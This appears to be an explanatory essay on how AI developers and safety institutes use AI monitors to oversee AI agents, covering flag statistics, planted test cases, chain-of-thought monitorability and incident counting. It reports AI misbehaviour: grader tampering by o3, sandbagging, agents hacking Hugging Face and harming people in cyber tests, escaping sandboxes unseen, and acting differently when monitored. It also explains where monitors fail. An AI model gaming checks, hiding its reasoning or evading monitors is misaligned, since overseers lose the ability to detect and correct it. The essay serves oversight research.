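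## AI monitors that watch AI agents, 2025–2026

Tests before release can't cover everything people will later ask a model to do, so AI developers also watch their models at work. They most closely watch agents, AI systems that write code, search the web and operate other software to carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that, once staff began to use it, failed in new ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to write new tests.

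Agents produce far more text than people can read. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of word fragments long. METR, which investigated the hack, spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help analyse the records, according to Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026). Companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI models as monitors during training, testing and ordinary use (METR, 2026).

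### From a transcript to an incident report

Monitoring usually takes four steps:

1. The company records what the agent does, such as the commands it runs and the files it changes, along with any reasoning it writes down.
2. A monitor, usually another AI model with instructions about what to look for, reads the record and gives it a suspicion score.
3. Records that score above a cutoff become flags, which go to human reviewers.
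4. The reviewers decide which flags are real incidents and what to do about them.

A lower cutoff catches more harmful sessions but also flags more harmless ones. Some monitors read the record only after the agent has finished. Others can stop the agent before it does harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, calls this a core approach in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

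OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer sequence of checks for the company's internal agents. Probes check the numbers inside the model as it works, a second model reviews the record, and an AI agent investigates suspicious cases. Another automated investigation follows before humans respond. OpenAI now monitors every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and every run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which such models learn from rewards.

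Managers do not see the records themselves. They see a few numbers, each of which can change even if the agents behave exactly as before:

| Number | What it measures | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of sessions that a monitor reads | New tools that nobody has connected to the monitor |
| Flags | Sessions that score above the cutoff | A different cutoff or new instructions |
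| Confirmed incidents | Flags that reviewers judge to be real | How many flags the reviewers have time to read |
| Recall on planted cases | Share of deliberately inserted harmful records that the monitor flags | Easier or harder planted cases |

A monitor can't flag a session it never receives. OpenAI has said that its monitoring of written reasoning would probably have caught the Hugging Face hack if it had been running (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). Coverage also limits the value of a high recall figure. A monitor that flags 90% of the harmful sessions it reads, but reads only 80% of all sessions, will flag 72% of the harmful ones, or fewer if the unread sessions are riskier than the rest.

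### Why confirmed incidents can measure reading capacity

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000,000 sessions in a month and 10 of them are harmful. The monitor reads them all, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%:

true flags = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false flags = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

This monitor is accurate, but fewer than 1% of its flags mark harmful sessions. If staff have time to read 100 of the 1,009 flags and pick them at random, they will find about one harmful session on average. They have a 39% chance of finding none, a 39% chance of finding one and a 22% chance of finding more.

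The dashboard may then show one incident for the month when there were ten. If the company hires enough reviewers to read 200 flags, the expected number of confirmed incidents rises from 0.9 to 1.8, even though the agents are no more dangerous. If the number of harmful sessions doubles to 20 and the staff still read 100 flags, the expected number also rises to 1.8. A manager who sees only confirmed incidents can't tell whether a rise comes from more review or more harm, and could lower the count just by cutting the review team.

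Reporting how many flags the staff read would help a lot. Finding one real case in a random 100 of the 1,009 flags suggests there are about ten in total. That estimate is very rough, since the 95% confidence interval runs from one to about 50, but a manager would know that the true number was probably higher than one.

Staff can read the flags with the highest scores first, which will find more harmful sessions than choosing at random if sessions with higher scores are more often harmful. They would still need to read a random sample of the other flags to estimate how many harmful sessions remain, much as a regulator needs some random inspections as well as targeted ones.

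A second monitor can also reduce the number of flags staff must review. If it keeps 90% of the true flags and rejects 95% of the false ones, about 8 true and 50 false flags remain, and the staff can read them all. This is a good argument for a system with several layers, like OpenAI's. But each layer can discard a real case. If four layers each keep 95% of the harmful cases that reach them, only about 81% get through all four, so the useful figure is recall for the whole system.

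Automatic responses need less human time than human investigation. Pausing 1,000 harmless sessions out of a million for an extra check might be tolerable, while asking people to investigate all 1,000 might be impossible. But the number of false alarms depends heavily on whether the monitor checks whole sessions or individual actions. If it checks each of 200 actions in a session separately, and each harmless action has an independent 0.1% chance of being falsely flagged, about 18% of harmless sessions will contain at least one false flag. A company that publishes a false positive rate should therefore state whether the rate is per action or per session.

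### What planted cases can show

A monitor's recall is hard to measure on real traffic because nobody knows how many harmful sessions it missed. In the example, the monitor misses one harmful session among the nearly 999,000 it did not flag. Someone who read 1,000 of those at random would have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. The victim survey in England and Wales could expose unrecorded crime because crime is common enough to turn up in a sample of households, but harm this rare by AI agents would be unlikely to turn up in a sample of sessions.

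Companies therefore plant cases, records in which they know that an agent did something harmful, and check whether the monitor flags them. Suppose it catches all 200 planted cases. If its true miss rate were 1.5%, the chance of a perfect result would be:

0.985 to the power of 200 ≈ 5%

The company can therefore be 95% confident that the monitor misses no more than about 1.5% of such cases. To lower that limit to 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 planted cases with no misses.

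These limits apply only to the kind of case the company planted. Testing a monitor on two hundred records of agents deleting files does not show whether it would notice an agent slanting the results of an experiment. Faisal (2026), in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, reports that AISI measured miss rates from 0.2% to 23% for the same retired monitor, depending on how researchers had prepared the test cases. Adding more cases of the easiest kind would have made the 0.2% figure more precise, but no better as an estimate of the miss rate for other kinds.

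OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents as well as simulated attacks. Recorded incidents are real, but somebody had to notice them first, so they may be easier to spot than incidents nobody has found.

Hall and Thompson tested several AI models as monitors on transcripts that METR's human reviewers had labelled. At a 5% false positive rate, the best models caught nearly all the cases in which an agent cheated on a task and about 80% of those in which an agent hid its abilities. Researchers had typically produced the cases of hidden ability by telling a model to do badly and then deleting the instruction from the record, so these cases may differ from ones that arise without prompting.

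A 5% false positive rate is workable for a few thousand transcripts, but in a million sessions it would produce about 50,000 false flags. Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tried are not suitable where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. The second conclusion holds best for behaviour that is fairly common. The calculation is:

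true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

If the monitor flags 12.5% of sessions, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, the true share of harmful sessions is (12.5 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 10%. The same method fails when only 10 sessions in a million are harmful, because if the false positive rate is really 5.01% instead of 5%, the difference adds about 100 false flags, ten times the number of harmful sessions.

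### Written reasoning as a proxy

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. This text can make a monitor's job much easier. In one of the transcripts that Hall and Thompson used, OpenAI's o3 model altered the program that graded its work and wrote in its chain of thought that the program would now accept every submission. All the models they tested as monitors recognised this as cheating.

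A model's written reasoning is still only a proxy for what the model computes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) calls monitoring this text a new but fragile opportunity and warns that more reinforcement learning could make the text drift away from ordinary language. Developers could also make it less useful to monitors by rewarding models for reasoning that looks good. That would be an instance of Goodhart's law in training, since a model might learn to produce better-looking text without behaving any better.

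The same thing can happen even if nobody trains a model on its written reasoning. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model and four of them misbehave. The monitor finds evidence of this in the reasoning of three, so the company discards them. Only one of the remaining seven misbehaves, which lowers the rate from 40% to 14%, but the monitor that caught three of the original four can't catch this one. Korbak and colleagues feared a similar effect if developers repeatedly used monitors to find and fix faults in their training.

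Davies and Bearman, who wrote their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, break the usefulness of written reasoning into five conditions. They chose one indicator for each from a list of 21 candidates:

| Condition | Proposed indicator |
|---|---|
| The model writes its reasoning down and needs to do so for hard problems | Outside access to the full text and to relevant facts about the model's design |
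| People can read it | A score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) |
| It reflects what the model actually computed | Results from several tests, each for a different kind of mismatch |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | Share of harmful test cases that the monitor misses |
| The reasoning adds something to the record of actions | Difference in detection with and without the reasoning |

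The second and third conditions are easy to confuse. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring a chain of thought on whether a person can follow it and whether it contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. A model could score well on both by writing a clear, complete argument unrelated to how it reached its answer. The paper leaves that problem to other tests.

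Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. At least one company had reported each of the five indicators, but none had reported all five. The companies mostly relied on their own private tests and used different methods, so outsiders couldn't repeat or compare the results. Davies and Bearman don't prescribe particular tests, partly to make gaming harder. That is sensible, but it also lets companies choose tests that make their models look good, and it won't make the results much easier to compare. A few shared test cases, replaced regularly and run alongside each company's own, would reduce both problems.

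### Signs that the reasoning is becoming less useful

In March 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The result was reassuring because a model that can't easily control its written reasoning is less able to leave out something a monitor would want to see. Six months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had substantially more control than its predecessors and was substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning, but it released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that concern for reputation may not be enough to make companies keep their models' reasoning readable.

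Part of the explanation may lie in what makes models better in general. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Models that got better at predicting text during initial training were also better at reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over what they write. Wang and colleagues call the two measures "imperfect proxies" but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

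If they are right, promising not to train models on their written reasoning isn't enough to avoid the problem, because better text prediction is one of developers' main goals. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link and asks all the leading companies to publish how it appears in their own models, as OpenAI has done.

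In tests before release, AISI measured how well models could reason without writing anything down. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The best result from earlier models was about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In a simulated test, recent models more often broke out of a restricted environment without alerting a monitor that read only their actions. AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening faster than the institute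 had expected.

These results show what models can do more than what they usually do. A model that can solve a hard problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and AISI gave no figures for how often models leave things out in real use. Results also differ between companies. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models but still described its reasoning as legible and informative. Anthropic's internal scores for reasoning that misrepresents what the model is doing have improved in its more powerful models. Still, a monitor that performed well in March may perform worse on a model released in September, so its recall should be measured again for each new model.

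Experts disagree about how much to worry about losing models' written reasoning. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on AISI's interviews with 25 people from AI companies, government, universities and other organisations. They disagreed about whether developers would switch to models that reason entirely in internal numbers instead of text, and about whether watching an agent's actions, and blocking or undoing suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm. Someone who thinks it would be enough has less reason to worry about losing the written reasoning.

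Experts also disagreed about whether tests that tempt a model to misbehave reveal much about real use, and whether a model trained to be open about its reasoning would stay open outside training. AISI argued in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that existing methods largely worked for the systems of the time but depended on conditions that were likely to weaken. It warned that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers did not routinely track many of the relevant properties.

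### Counting AI incidents

Public counts of AI incidents have even more gaps than a company's own. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. NIST, the US standards agency, held the workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants complained that it was often unclear what to monitor, that there were no trusted standards, and that they did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour. Human reviewers may also be unable to keep up as companies give AI systems to more users.

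The report covers much more than misbehaving agents, including service failures, security and legal compliance. It records what experts said and does not measure how often each gap leads to harm. But Davies and Bearman's review suggests that common methods were still lacking in the autumn of 2026, at least for written reasoning.

Rao and colleagues found that each public incident database uses its own criteria, and one participant pointed out that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Suppose AI systems cause 100 serious failures in one year, and a database lists the 10 that journalists report. The next year there are 80 failures, but AI is in the news more and journalists report 20. The number of incidents added to the database doubles even though failures fell by a fifth. Like confidential reports from pilots, such a database is much better for learning what can go wrong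 than for measuring how often it does.

AISI was careful with its counts when it used a monitor to look for models cheating on its tests. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false flags, then checked it against examples of cheating that people had found by hand. Because the monitor might still have missed some cases, they published the counts as lower bounds. One attempt to cheat set off a separate security alert, which shows that ordinary computer security can catch some misbehaviour without an AI model judging whether it looks suspicious.

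*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI models to study users' responses and find failures that nobody had thought to test for. Patients and relatives at Stafford Hospital similarly noticed harm that the official indicators had missed. But OpenAI's method depends on users noticing that something is wrong. Someone who asks an agent for a working program may be pleased with the result and never learn that the agent went beyond its instructions to produce it.

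### How AI monitors differ from earlier systems

The advisers who graded Vietnam's hamlets often could not visit them all. An AI monitor can read every session it receives, and it has no career incentives to bias its ratings. It can also be run on old records, a considerable advantage over almost every earlier system. A company that has kept its agents' transcripts can run a new monitor on last year's sessions as well as this year's, so a better measure need not make the two years hard to compare, as the 1970 redesign of the hamlet ratings did with earlier and later scores.

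Unlike a hamlet or a refinery, an AI agent can change in response to the monitor. North Vietnamese drivers could avoid the Igloo White sensors only by finding other roads, but training can change how an agent behaves everywhere. AISI found that models sometimes perform differently when they are monitored, a problem closely related to evaluation awareness. This matters even if an agent has no plan to deceive anyone, because developers may have kept the versions that raised few flags.

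The monitor may also share the agent's weaknesses. While investigating the Hugging Face hack, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models helping with the analysis, "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. Such a monitor might accept an agent's excuse for breaking a rule. Two models from the same company could have similar blind spots because they learned from similar data. Hall and Thompson are beginning to study whether models judge others from the same company fairly. A monitor from another company may help, though models from different companies also learn from much of the same text.

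### Correctives that people have tried

Several repairs from earlier fields now have AI versions. One, built by Anthropic researchers, is a second instrument that does not rely on the model's written reasoning. One copy of the model turns its internal numbers into a plain-language description, and another tries to reconstruct the numbers from it. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but had not written so (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

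They confirmed the findings with other methods, which mattered because training did not directly reward the descriptions for being true. Both halves of the instrument start as copies of the model they examine, so the instrument is less independent of that model than a satellite is of the ground air monitor it checks.

Developers may also be able to make written reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tested a training stage that rewards reasoning when it helps predict the model's own output. The reward doesn't depend on a monitor's verdict, so the model isn't directly rewarded for avoiding flags. Monitoring improved in three research models whose reasoning had become less useful because of other training, with smaller signs of benefit in models whose reasoning was undamaged. These results are promising, but reasoning can help predict what a model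 will do without revealing why, and nobody yet knows whether the improvement would survive long training in a leading commercial model.

Outsiders have also begun to examine monitoring systems from within. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes weaknesses in the system as it stood in July, including incomplete coverage of internal agents. OpenAI has told METR that it has since fixed the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards. METR had not checked this claim when Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) appeared. Anthropic had allowed METR to do a similar exercise by March.

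AISI has shown that an overseer can apply the same discipline to itself. In August 2026 it disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people, well beyond their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, added monitoring during tests and reconsidered their design. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that most testing resumed within about two months. AISI made monitoring a condition of continuing the work, whereas BP never made work at Texas City depend on its falling maintenance figures.

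Other fixes are largely untried. AI companies still decide which outsiders may examine their monitors and for how long, much as plants in Gujarat chose their own auditors before the experiment there. Davies and Bearman propose evaluators who work inside the companies or an independent verification organisation, either of which could repeat the companies' tests with fuller access. An outside body could also write test cases, plant them without warning and publish the share caught by the whole system, from the first monitor to the final human decision.

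No one appears to have published a randomised comparison of these arrangements like the one in Gujarat. Such a comparison should be easier with AI, because nobody has to go back to a factory to repeat a reading. A company can give the same transcripts to two review teams, tell only one of them that outsiders will recheck a random fifth of its decisions, and see which team catches more of the planted cases.
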